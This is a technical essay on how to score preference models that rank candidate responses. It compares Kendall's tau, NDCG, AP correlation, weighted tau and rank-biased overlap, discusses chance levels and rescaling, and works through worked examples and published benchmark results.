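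GPT-5 had difficulty partly because it used only about 20 distinct scores, which left two thirds of the pairs tied. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, Landesberg compared these scores with GPT-5's answers when it had to judge the two responses against each other.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on pairs not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with each tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
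| Recovery rate | 21.1% | 61.2% |

An evaluator who dropped the tied pairs would have seen a six-point improvement but missed most of the change. The set included 500 easy pairs, which raised the recovery rates. The advantage of direct comparison was less consistent in best-of-4 tests.

The last two rows of the table are nearly the same measure. With two candidates, the normalised selection value is 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, so its average is twice the accuracy, minus one, which equals tau. Applying this formula to the accuracies of 60.5% and 80.6% gives Landesberg's recovery rates to within rounding.

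Measures based on quality need a number for each response, which an ordering doesn't supply. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) questions whether responses have any true numerical quality beyond their order if people only ever compare them. It therefore measures a preference model's error by how often the model gets the winner of a pair wrong, counting half an error when either the model's preference or the true preference is a tie, but not both. Using another preference model as the reference gives exact numbers, but their spacing depends on how that model was trained. Normalised selection value stays the same if all the qualities shift by a constant or double, but nonlinear changes of scale can alter it. For example, squaring the qualities 9, 8, 4 and 3 lowers the score for choosing B from 0.67 to 0.56 without changing anyone's preferences.

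Test sets with one right response and three equally wrong ones avoid the problem. Normalised selection value is then always 1 for a right choice and −1/3 for a wrong one, so if top-one accuracy is a, the average is (4a − 1)/3. This average gives the same information as top-one accuracy, with a different zero point.

### The discarded annotation

A human ranking of ten responses orders 45 pairs, but top-one accuracy uses only which response ranked first. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* objects to ignoring the rest of the ranking. A model that identifies the best of three responses has zero regret even if it can't tell the second from the third, and the paper argues that a reward model should provide "a nuanced understanding of the relative quality of all responses". The objection is sound for a model that supplies rewards in training, but much weaker for selection, where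 a measure that used the full ranking would penalise mistakes in ordering responses that the user never sees.

Ties are also a practical problem. Diaz notes that reciprocal rank has few possible values, so good systems often tie and are hard to tell apart. Preference models can tie just as often. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, two preference models each chose from four responses to 2,985 prompts, and GPT-4 compared the chosen responses. It declared a tie on 58% of the prompts, so those prompts didn't show which model was better. An evaluator who looks only at the chosen response needs more prompts to compensate for the ties.

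Diaz breaks ties at the top by looking further down the ranking, much as a dictionary orders words by their second letter when the first is the same. He calls this method lexicographic precision. It never reverses a difference in reciprocal rank on a given request. Diaz works with search results that are either relevant or not, but the rule also applies to a full ranking. Replacing each response in a model's order with its human rank gives (2, 1, 3, 4) for Model 1, (1, 2, 4, 3) for Model 2, and (1, 4, 3, 2) for Model 3. Model 1 loses to both others at first place, and Model 2 beats Model 3 at second place.

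The top place takes priority only within each prompt. To average over prompts, the evaluator has to decide how much each win counts. One of Diaz's two options counts every win equally, so many wins at second or third place can outweigh a few at first. The other weights each win by the difference in reciprocal rank at the place where the tie breaks, which reduces this risk because differences lower down are usually smaller.

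A better reason to keep the lower part of the ranking, even if the model is used only for selection, is that the responses in a test are a sample of what the language model might have written. If the language model hadn't written A, Model 3 would have chosen D, the worst of the remaining responses. An evaluator who has the full human ranking can check for such failures by running the selection on every smaller set of candidates. The table shows how often each model selects the best response in the set, followed by its average regret with grades of 7, 6, 4 and 1.

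| Candidates | Model 1 (B A C D) | Model 2 (A B D C) | Model 3 (A D C B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (six possible sets) | 83%, regret 0.17 | 83%, regret 0.50 | 50%, regret 1.67 |
| 3 (four possible sets) | 50%, regret 0.50 | 100%, regret 0 | 75%, regret 1.25 |
| 4 (one set) | 0%, regret 1 | 100%, regret 0 | 100%, regret 0 |

The percentages in the first row are the pairwise accuracies from the previous section. Pairwise accuracy, and therefore tau, is the top-one accuracy of a system that chooses between two candidates drawn at random from the list. Whether Model 1 is better than Model 3 depends on how many candidates the system generates. With two, Model 1 is clearly better, and with all four it is worse. With three, Model 3 picks the best response more often, but Model 1 has lower regret because the only two responses it misorders are nearly equal in quality.

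## Measures that weight errors by position

Tau gives a swap at the bottom of a ranking the same weight as a swap at the top, while top-one accuracy measures only whether the top choice is correct. Several other measures use the whole ranking but penalise errors near the top more heavily. Most of them come from research on search engines, where users read results from the top and may stop at any point. The user of a best-of-N system sees only one response, so the same weights may not be appropriate.

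Position only matters on lists of at least three responses. On a pair without grades, each of these measures has one value for the right order and another for the wrong order, so it gives the same information as pairwise accuracy. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) built a test from 2,830 pairs and checked it against results from best-of-N selection and PPO training. It scored the test with plain accuracy, and because the test uses pairs, a positional measure would have added no information.

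### The parts of NDCG

The best-known positional measure is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). In *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2013) credit it with two advantages over many other search measures: it allows degrees of relevance and gives lower positions less weight.

An evaluator first assigns each response a **gain**, which is a number for how good it is. Each place in the model's order has a **discount**, a weight that shrinks further down the list. The usual discount for place r is 1/log₂(1 + r), which is 1 for first place, 0.631 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.431 for fourth. Multiplying each response's gain by the discount for its place and adding up the results gives the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

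DCG = g₁/log₂2 + g₂/log₂3 + … + g_N/log₂(N + 1)

Here g₁ is the gain of the response that the model ranks first, g₂ the gain of the one it ranks second, and so on. **Normalisation** then divides this sum by the largest one available, which the human order gives:

NDCG = DCG of the model's order / DCG of the human order

Suppose the gains of A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Place | Discount | Human order | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
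|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | A: 3 | B: 2 | A: 3 | A: 3 |
| 2nd | 0.631 | B: 1.262 | A: 1.893 | B: 1.262 | D: 0 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | C: 0.5 | C: 0.5 | D: 0 | C: 0.5 |
| 4th | 0.431 | D: 0 | D: 0 | C: 0.431 | B: 0.861 |
| DCG | | 4.762 | 4.393 | 4.693 | 4.361 |
| NDCG | | 1 | 0.922 | 0.985 | 0.916 |

Tau gives Models 1 and 2 the same score, but NDCG scores Model 2 higher. However, NDCG also scores Model 1 slightly higher than Model 3, even though Model 1 would give the user B and Model 3 would give the user A. The differences look small partly because NDCG can't get close to zero on a list this short with these gains.

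### How the gains decide the verdict

Swapping two responses changes DCG by the difference between their gains times the difference between the discounts at their positions. Model 1 swaps A and B, whose gains differ by 1, across positions whose discounts differ by 0.369, so it loses 0.369. Model 3's order is the human order with B and D swapped. Their gains differ by 2 and the discounts by 0.200, so it loses 0.401. NDCG therefore penalizes a moderate mistake in the lower positions slightly more than a small one at the top.

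A different set of gains reverses the result, even with the same rankings. Wang and colleagues give 2^y − 1 as an example of a formula that turns a relevance grade y into a gain. If y is the number of responses that people rank below a given response, the gains become 7, 3, 1 and 0. Model 1 then scores 0.84, Model 2 0.99 and Model 3 0.94. With the usual discount, Model 1 beats Model 3 whenever the gap in gain between A and B is less than about 54% of the gap between B and D.

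An evaluator who uses real grades must still decide whether to transform them, and that decision can change which model wins. With the grades from earlier (7, 6, 4 and 1) as gains, Model 1 beats Model 3 by 0.97 to 0.92. The formula 2^y − 1 turns the same grades into 127, 63, 15 and 1, and Model 3 then wins by 0.93 to 0.86. The transformation makes a response graded 7 worth about twice as much as one graded 6, which few labelers using a seven-point scale would have intended.

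Such a reversal is rare with four responses and evenly spaced gains. Of the 24 possible orders, only Model 1's puts the wrong response first and still outscores an order that puts the right response first, and the only such order it outscores is Model 3's. The problem grows as the list gets longer. With ten responses and gains of 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, a model that puts the eighth-best response first and orders the rest correctly scores 0.84, while a model that puts the best response first and reverses the rest scores 0.82.

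For lists of up to seven responses, gains of 2^y − 1 ensure that every order with the right first choice outscores every order with a wrong first choice. This is not guaranteed for lists of eight or more.

Wen, Lou and colleagues used evenly spaced gains when they tested measures on lists of five responses, assigning gains from 4 down to 0 in the order of the reference ranking. They describe the resulting NDCG as a smooth version of their reciprocal rank, which depends only on the chosen response. The resemblance is loose, since their NDCG can score a model that chose the second-best response higher than one that chose the best. As printed, their formula's discount also divides by log₂(1), which is zero, for one response in every list. Adding 1 inside the logarithm would give the usual discount, so this is probably a misprint.

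### The choice of discount

Wang and colleagues trace the discount to the observation that users are less likely to view a document the lower it ranks. That explains why the weights should fall, but they note, citing earlier work, that nobody had offered a sound theoretical reason for using a logarithm beyond its smooth decay.

The logarithmic discount also has two versions. *The Anatomy of a Search and Mining System for Digital Archives* (2016) uses log₂(r), the logarithm of the rank itself, instead of log₂(1 + r). Because log₂(1) is 0, first place has to be exempt from the discount, and because log₂(2) is 1, second place also keeps its full weight. Swapping the top two responses therefore doesn't change the score, so Model 1 gets a perfect score.

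The table shows the effect of several choices on the running example. An evaluator can also cut the list off after place k, which gives every later place a weight of zero. The resulting measure is called NDCG@k.

| Gains | Discounts for places 1 to 4 | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 (usual) | 0.922 | 0.985 | 0.916 |
| 7, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 (usual) | 0.843 | 0.993 | 0.936 |
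| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0.63, 0.5 (log of the rank itself) | 1 | 0.977 | 0.822 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 (1/r) | 0.885 | 0.981 | 0.885 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.63, 0, 0 (NDCG@2) | 0.913 | 1 | 0.704 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 (NDCG@1) | 0.667 | 1 | 1 |

Model 1 goes from a perfect score to the lowest of the three, and with a discount of 1/r it ties exactly with Model 3. Readers can't tell which kinds of mistake an NDCG score penalises unless the paper also reports the gains, discount and cut-off.

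NDCG@1 is the gain of the chosen response divided by the gain of the best one. Like normalised selection value, it measures only the quality of the chosen response, but it does so relative to a gain of zero, whereas normalised selection value uses the average response as its baseline.

Wang and colleagues offer some theoretical support for slow discounts. They show that as a list grows without limit, the standard NDCG of every ranking function approaches 1, so good and bad functions get almost the same score. But on large enough lists, the better of two substantially different functions still consistently scores higher. This consistency also holds for other discounts that fall more slowly than 1/r, but not for those that fall substantially faster. The result applies to a single list that keeps growing, whereas a test of preference models keeps its lists at three to ten responses and adds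 more prompts, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a logarithmic discount there.

Researchers can also test discounts against people's behaviour. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) compares several discounts by how well the resulting NDCG scores identified which search results users preferred. Using no discount did relatively badly, as did the steep square discount and a base-5 logarithm, which leaves the first five places at full weight. The base-2 logarithm, the square root and 1/r did better. This supports a moderate discount for people reading a page of search results. A similar test for preference models would need to record how people use the responses, and with best-of-N selection they receive only one.

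### AP correlation

In 2008, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson proposed a correlation that keeps tau's scale of −1 to 1 but gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. They named it AP correlation, after average precision, another search measure. It needs no gains or discount function.

To compute it, start at second place in the model's order. At each place, find the share of the responses above it that people also rank above it. Average these shares over all places from the second down, double the result and subtract 1:

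AP correlation = 2/(N − 1) × [c₂/1 + c₃/2 + … + c_N/(N − 1)] − 1

Here c_i is the number of responses above place i that belong above the response in that place.

| Place | Model 1 (B A C D) | Model 2 (A B D C) | Model 3 (A D C B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 3rd | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 4th | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Average share | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| AP correlation | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

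Average precision (AP) correlation is pairwise accuracy with unequal weights, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Every place below the first carries the same total weight, divided equally among its pairs with the responses above it. In a list of four, each of these places carries a third of the weight. Second place has only one such pair, so swapping the top two responses in a correctly ordered list lowers the score by 0.67. Fourth place has three, so swapping the bottom two lowers it by only 0.22.

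Despite this emphasis on the top, AP correlation still gives Model 1 a higher score than Model 3. Model 3 gets the top pair right, but its three mistakes lower down carry a larger total penalty than Model 1's single mistake.

### Weighted tau

A more flexible approach is to choose the weight of each pair directly. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) does this for Kendall's tau. Each response has a weight of one divided by its rank, and a pair's weight is the sum of its two responses' weights. The score is the weight of the concordant pairs minus the weight of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight.

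If the ranks come from the human order, the weights in a list of four are as follows.

| Pair | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The weights of all the pairs add up to 6.25. Model 1 gets A–B wrong and scores 1 − 2 × 1.5/6.25 = 0.52. Model 2 gets C–D wrong and scores 0.81. Model 3 gets the three pairs that don't include A wrong. Their weights add up to 2.17, so it scores 0.31.

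Confusing A, the best response, with D, the worst, weighs less than confusing A with B, the second-best, even though it is a much bigger mistake. The weights depend on how near the top the two responses are, not on how far apart they are. NDCG accounts for both because it multiplies the difference in the two responses' gains by the difference in their discounts.

Vigna's reason for weighting the top came from very long lists. He compared ways of ranking the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by importance. Counting incoming links and running the PageRank algorithm put nearly the same pages at the top, yet tau between the two rankings was only 0.75, while weighted tau was 0.95. Obscure pages vastly outnumber famous ones, so noisy differences in how they were ranked lowered the unweighted figure. Among pages with one or two incoming links, tau was 0.31. This argument doesn't apply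 to a list of four responses, which has no large group of obscure items to outweigh the top.

How quickly the weights fall with rank matters even on short lists. On the Wikipedia data, logarithmic weights gave almost the same results as ordinary tau, while weights of one over the square of the rank made all the sensible rankings look identical. Vigna chose weights of one over the rank as a compromise. On the running example, using one over the square of the rank gives Model 1 a score of 0.41 and Model 3 a score of 0.60, which reverses their order.

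An earlier weighted tau by Shieh, which multiplies the two responses' weights instead of adding them, also scores Model 3 higher than Model 1, at 0.49 to 0.31. Vigna preferred addition because multiplication gives very little weight to a pair containing the first and last items. Iman and Conover's top-weighted version of rho replaces each rank i with the sum 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N before computing the correlation. Model 3 again scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.48.

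An evaluator also has to decide which ranking's positions set the weights. Vigna uses the positions from an outside standard if there is one, and otherwise computes the score with each ranking's positions and averages the two results. The choice makes no difference for Models 1, 2 and 3, but it does for the two orders on which the versions of reciprocal rank gave different results.

| Model's order | Human positions | Model's positions | Average |
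|---|---|---|---|
| B C D A | −0.31 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| D A B C | 0.17 | −0.31 | −0.07 |

Weights based on human positions penalise a model most for ranking the best response low, while weights based on the model's positions penalise it most for ranking the worst response high. Only the model-based weights give a higher score to the first model, which is the better selector of the two. Averaging the two weighted scores gives the models equal results, as ordinary tau does. AP correlation also depends on which ranking is used. The first model scores 0.33 and the second −0.22 when the evaluator works down the model's list, and these scores are reversed when the evaluator works down the human list. For selection, therefore, the weights should come from the model's order, even though the human ranking is the obvious outside standard.

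### Rank-biased overlap

Rank-biased overlap compares the sets of items at the top of two lists instead of counting pairs. Webber, Moffat and Zobel designed it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010) for cases such as comparing two search engines, whose results may share only some pages and may continue far beyond what anyone has looked at.

The agreement at depth d is the share of the top d items that the two lists have in common. Rank-biased overlap is a weighted average of the agreements at every depth:

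RBO = (1 − p) × [agreement at 1 + p × agreement at 2 + p² × agreement at 3 + …]

The number p, between 0 and 1, represents a reader's persistence, which is the probability that the reader goes on to the next item after each one. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, use values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, which correspond to readers who compare 5, 10 and 20 results on average.

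The sum goes on forever, and a list of responses doesn't. If the calculation simply stops after n places, two identical rankings have an agreement of 1 at each of those depths, and their score is

(1 − p) × (1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹) = 1 − pⁿ

With p = 0.9, a perfect match scores only 0.34 on a list of four, 0.41 on a list of five and 0.65 on a list of ten, because the rest of the weight lies beyond the end of the list. Evaluators who don't know this could mistake a perfect ranking for a poor one, or wrongly compare scores from lists of different lengths.

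The usual remedy is extrapolation, which assumes that agreement stays the same at every depth beyond the last one observed. When both rankings contain the same n responses, agreement at depth n is always 1, so extrapolation adds pⁿ to every score and identical rankings score 1.

| Depth | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
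| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extrapolated score, p = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Extrapolated score, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.83 |

Model 3 beats Model 1 here for every value of p, but on longer lists the order can change. With five responses and p = 0.9, a model scores 0.90 if it swaps only the top two responses, and 0.88 if it ranks the best response first but reverses the rest. Setting p to 0.5 or less prevents this at any length, because first place then has at least half of the total weight.

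Extrapolation also raises the scores of bad rankings. With p = 0.9 and four responses, 73% of the weight falls at depth four or beyond, where any two orders agree completely, so even a reversed ranking scores 0.78. Dividing the cut-off score by 1 − pⁿ also gives a perfect match a score of 1, but it lowers the reversed ranking's score to 0.37 and spreads the three models' scores out to 0.71, 0.92 and 0.79.

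Rank-biased overlap adds little when people have ranked every response. It is more useful when annotators name only their favourite three out of ten, because tau, rho and AP correlation all need a complete order.

### What a discount means when the user gets one response

DCG has a simple interpretation that doesn't involve anyone reading down a page. Suppose a system uses the response in place r of the model's order with probability w_r. The expected quality of the response it uses is

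w₁ × quality of 1st + w₂ × quality of 2nd + … + w_N × quality of Nth

This is DCG with the probabilities as discounts and the qualities as gains. Choosing discounts therefore means assuming how often the system will use the response in each place. For a list of four, the usual discounts divided by their total are about 39%, 25%, 20% and 17%. Standard NDCG would therefore suit a system that returned the preference model's first choice about two times in five and its last choice about one time in six, but nobody would build such a system. In best-of-N selection from a fixed set of candidates, the probabilities are 100% for first place and zero for the rest, so the appropriate version is NDCG@1.

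The other places should get some weight if the system shows several responses at once. An interface might display four drafts in the model's order, and users might always read the first but read the others less often. The discounts should then be the measured reading rates. Adding up the gains may still be wrong, because someone who needs one email will send the best draft they have read and ignore the others, whereas someone researching a topic can learn from every relevant document. If users read the top two drafts and take the better one, they will choose A whether Model 1, 2 or 3 ranked the drafts.

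Filtering training data calls for different weights. If a developer keeps the top two of four responses and trains on both equally, the first two places should have equal weight and the other two none. Model 1 keeps A and B, the best possible pair, while Model 3 keeps A and D. With gains of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an undiscounted score cut off at two is 1 for Model 1 and 0.6 for Model 3. Standard NDCG@2 gives Model 1 0.91 because it penalises the order of A and B, which the developer treats the same.

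A discount also makes sense when the evaluator doesn't know which responses will be available. Suppose the four test responses represent what a language model might write, and the deployed system will choose from m of them drawn at random. The response in place r is chosen only if the draw includes it and the other m − 1 candidates all come from places below it. Its probability of being chosen is the share of possible draws in which this happens.

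| Chance that the system uses each place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual NDCG discounts, as shares | 39% | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| Best of two | 50% | 33% | 17% | 0% |
| Best of three | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Best of all four | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weights for the best of two decrease linearly. With evenly spaced gains, they rank models in the same order as Spearman's rho, so rho suits a system that picks between two random candidates. The discount should be steeper when there are more candidates. On a list of four, the usual logarithmic discount is too flat for any system that chooses between two or more candidates. An evaluator who expects two, three or four candidates with equal probability can average the last three rows and use weights of 75%, 19%, 6% and 0%. With those weights and gains of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Model 3 scores 0.86 and Model 1 scores 0.79.

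Reward-based training gives no such reason to weight errors at the top more heavily. In group relative policy optimisation with evenly spaced scores, Model 2's swap at the bottom distorts the rewards as much as Model 1's swap at the top, but standard NDCG scores Model 2 at 0.985 and Model 1 at 0.922.

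## What a score means when few responses are ranked

Model 3's ranking scores 0.916 on standard NDCG and 0 on tau, partly because the two measures use different scales. A model that ordered four responses at random would average 0.81 on NDCG and 0 on tau. To interpret any of these scores, a reader needs to know the average score for a random ordering and the lowest possible score.

### Chance levels and floors

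The chance level of a measure is its average over all possible orders. Four responses have 24 orders, few enough to score every one.

| Measure | Fully reversed order | Random order, on average | Perfect order | Values possible on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Kendall's tau | −1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Spearman's rho | −1 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Top-one accuracy | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
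| Reciprocal rank | 0.25 | 0.52 | 1 | 4 |
| NDCG, gains 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1 | 24 |
| Rank-biased overlap, extrapolated, p = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 1 | 9 |

A random order is equally likely to put any of the four responses first, so the chance level of reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52. For NDCG, the response in each place has an average gain of 1.5, and the four discounts add up to 2.562. The average DCG is therefore 3.842, and dividing it by the best possible DCG of 4.762 gives a chance level of 0.81. The reversed order has a DCG of 2.923, so the lowest possible NDCG is 0.61.

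An NDCG of 0.75 may look respectable, but on this list it is worse than guessing.

The chance levels of some metrics also change with the length of the list. Those of pairwise accuracy, tau and rho do not depend on length. The others are described below.

| Responses | Top-one accuracy | Reciprocal rank | NDCG, evenly spaced gains | NDCG, gains of 2^y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
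| 4 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

With ten responses, an NDCG of 0.7 is well above chance if the gain is 2^y − 1 but well below chance if the gain is y, where y is the number of responses that people rank below the one in question.

### What each number means in words

Pairwise accuracy has the simplest interpretation. If it is averaged over prompts, an accuracy of 80% means that the model has an 80% chance of ordering two random responses to a random prompt as people do. The equivalent tau of 0.6 is the probability of ordering the pair correctly minus the probability of ordering it incorrectly. Rho has a similar interpretation, except that pairs further apart in the human ranking count for more.

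Top-one accuracy is the probability that the model chooses the response people like best. Regret is in the same units as the grades, so an average regret of 0.8 on a seven-point scale means the chosen response is graded 0.8 points below the best candidate on average. A normalised selection value of 0.4 means the model achieves 40% of the possible gain over a random pick.

Taking the inverse of a mean reciprocal rank does not give the average rank. For a random pick from four responses, the inverse is 1/0.52 = 1.92, while the average rank is 2.5. Models that make quite different choices can also have the same score. A model that chooses the best of four responses on half of the prompts and the second-best on the other half scores 0.75, as does one that chooses the best on two thirds of the prompts and the worst on the rest.

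NDCG is the share of the best attainable weighted total, which means little without the weights. Fuhr (2017) makes this criticism of differences in NDCG between search engines in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, and contrasts NDCG with precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. If each query returns ten results, a gain of 0.02 in precision is one more relevant document for every five queries.

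For a preference model, an increase of 0.02 in top-one accuracy means one more correct choice for every 50 prompts. On lists of four with evenly spaced gains, the same increase in NDCG could come from correcting a swap of the top two responses on about one prompt in four. Correcting a swap of the bottom two on every prompt would add only 0.015.

### One prompt says very little

Tau can take only seven values on a list of four.

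| Tau | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of the 24 orders | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A model that ranks four responses at random will, on average, produce a perfect ranking on one prompt in 24. It will get a tau of at least 0.67 on one prompt in six, and a positive tau on three in eight. A single tau of 0.67 is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict people's preferences. Averaging over 100 prompts removes most of the effect of chance, and a random model's average tau will usually fall within 0.1 of zero.

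An average tau doesn't show how the scores vary from prompt to prompt. With four responses per prompt, a model could average 0.33 by scoring 0.33 on every prompt, or by ranking the responses perfectly on two thirds of the prompts and in reverse on the rest. It would order two thirds of the pairs correctly in both cases. Its top-one accuracy would be 67% in the second case, but 40% in the first if the five orders with a tau of 0.33 were equally common. A histogram with a bar for each of the seven possible scores would distinguish the two cases.

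### Rescaling against chance

Scores on different measures become easier to compare if the evaluator subtracts the chance level and divides by the distance from chance to a perfect score:

rescaled score = (score − chance level) / (perfect score − chance level)

After rescaling, guessing scores 0 on average and a perfect order scores 1 on every measure. A rescaled score of 0.4 is what a model would average if it ranked 40% of prompts perfectly and guessed on the others. Rescaling pairwise accuracy gives tau, which runs from −1 to 1. Rescaled NDCG has the same range when the gains are evenly spaced.

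| Rescaled score | Model 1 (B A C D) | Model 2 (A B D C) | Model 3 (A D C B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy (tau) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| NDCG, gains 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Reciprocal rank | −0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-one accuracy | −0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The differences that remain within a column come from what the measures count.

Rescaling also makes published figures easier to compare. In *RMGAP*, the best purpose-built preference model had a pairwise accuracy of 70% and a top-one accuracy of 49%, which rescale to 0.40 and 0.32, a much smaller drop. Scores from lists of different lengths become comparable too. A top-one accuracy of 50% on lists of four and one of 40% on lists of ten both rescale to 0.33.

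Papers often report percentage improvements, which depend heavily on whether scores are measured from zero or from chance. If top-one accuracy on lists of four rises from 30% to 35%, the raw score has risen by a sixth, but the margin over the 25% expected from guessing has doubled. Reporting the difference in percentage points avoids this problem, because it is five either way.

None of this changes which of two models scores higher on a given measure when all the lists are the same length. This also treats a score of 1 as attainable, which it may not be when raters disagree. Beating chance can also be a low bar. Ma and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to tell the preferred response from the rejected one in the pairs of *Personalized RewardBench*. One used only the frequencies of 150 common function words, and the other used only features such as length and punctuation. They were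 right on 61% to 65% of held-out pairs. Ma and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that style alone can't solve the test. But in the arts and entertainment category, four of the six preference models with numerical scores did worse than the function-word classifier's 65%.

The classifiers had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own pairs. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored 75.9% in the lifestyle category. That is 52% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, but only about a third of the way from the better style classifier to a perfect score. Given each user's actual criteria, the same model scored between 98% and 99% in all three categories, so a nearly perfect score was possible.

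### The same result as 0.92 and 0.26

*Personalized RewardBench* also shows how far apart two unscaled measures can be in a published result. To check the benchmark against results in use, Ma and colleagues ranked six preference models by benchmark accuracy and by the quality of the responses the models picked in best-of-16 selection, then compared the two rankings. The ranked items are preference models instead of responses, but the arithmetic is the same for any list of six.

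| Preference model | Mean benchmark accuracy | Benchmark rank | Best-of-16 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 |

The benchmark ranked the best model first but the second-best last. It ordered 9 of the 15 pairs correctly, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.2. Ma and colleagues report four other measures.

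| Measure | Score | Random order | Perfect order | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.918 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.8 | 0.573 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Weighted tau | 0.341 | 0 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.257 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |

One paper computes NDCG for six responses with gains of 63, 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1, so a random order scores 0.70 on average and the worst possible order scores 0.50. Two older benchmarks tested for comparison scored 0.66 and 0.70, no better than a random order. The paper also reports rank-biased overlap without extrapolating beyond the six responses, so a perfect order scores only 0.74.

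Rescaling narrows the gap between NDCG and rho, but only to 0.73 against 0.26. The rest of the gap comes from the gains: the best model has more than half of the total, so any order that puts it first has an NDCG of at least 0.90, and any other order has at most 0.88. An NDCG of 0.918 therefore mostly reflects that the benchmark ranked the best model first, which a random guess would do one time in six. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, 13% score at least as high as the benchmark's order on NDCG, and about a third do on rho.

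The researchers repeated the comparison after training a language model against each preference model with PPO. NDCG rose to 0.927 and rho to 0.371. InternLM2 7B again came first and the 1.8B model second.

Ma and colleagues conclude that performance on the benchmark "strongly correlates" with the quality of the resulting responses, but their data support the narrower claim that the benchmark identified the best of six models under both methods. That is useful to a developer who has to pick one, but a rho of 0.26 or 0.37 on six items gives little information about the rest of the order. They defend the rankings by pointing out that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per category, with a margin of error of about three points. Yet the 1B and 3B Skywork models are only 0.1 points apart, and swapping them would lower rho for best-of-16 selection from 0.26 to 0.20. With six items,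 rho moves in steps of 0.057, so the four decimal places in the paper imply more precision than the data can provide. Fuhr also includes reporting too many decimal places in his list of common mistakes.

### Whether these scores may be averaged

Every score so far in this section has been an average over prompts. Search-engine researchers have argued since 2017 about whether reciprocal rank and NDCG can legitimately be averaged this way.

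The argument relies on types of measurement scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out in 1946. On an ordinal scale, numbers show only which of two things is greater. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal numerical differences represent equal differences in the thing measured. By Stevens's rules, an average requires at least an interval scale.

Fuhr argues that reciprocal rank is only ordinal. The score falls by 0.5 when the first relevant document moves from first place to second, and by the same amount when it moves from second place to infinity. In his example, one search engine puts the first relevant document at ranks 1, 2 and 4 on three queries, and another puts it at rank 2 every time. The first has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.58 against 0.50) but the worse average rank (2.33 against 2). He recommends averaging the ranks instead.

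Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr extended the criticism in 2021 to most of the common search measures, including NDCG. They proposed replacing each measure's possible scores with equally spaced ones in the same order. For reciprocal rank on a list of four, this would turn 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 into 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) applies the same criticism to average precision and rejects averaging it over queries.

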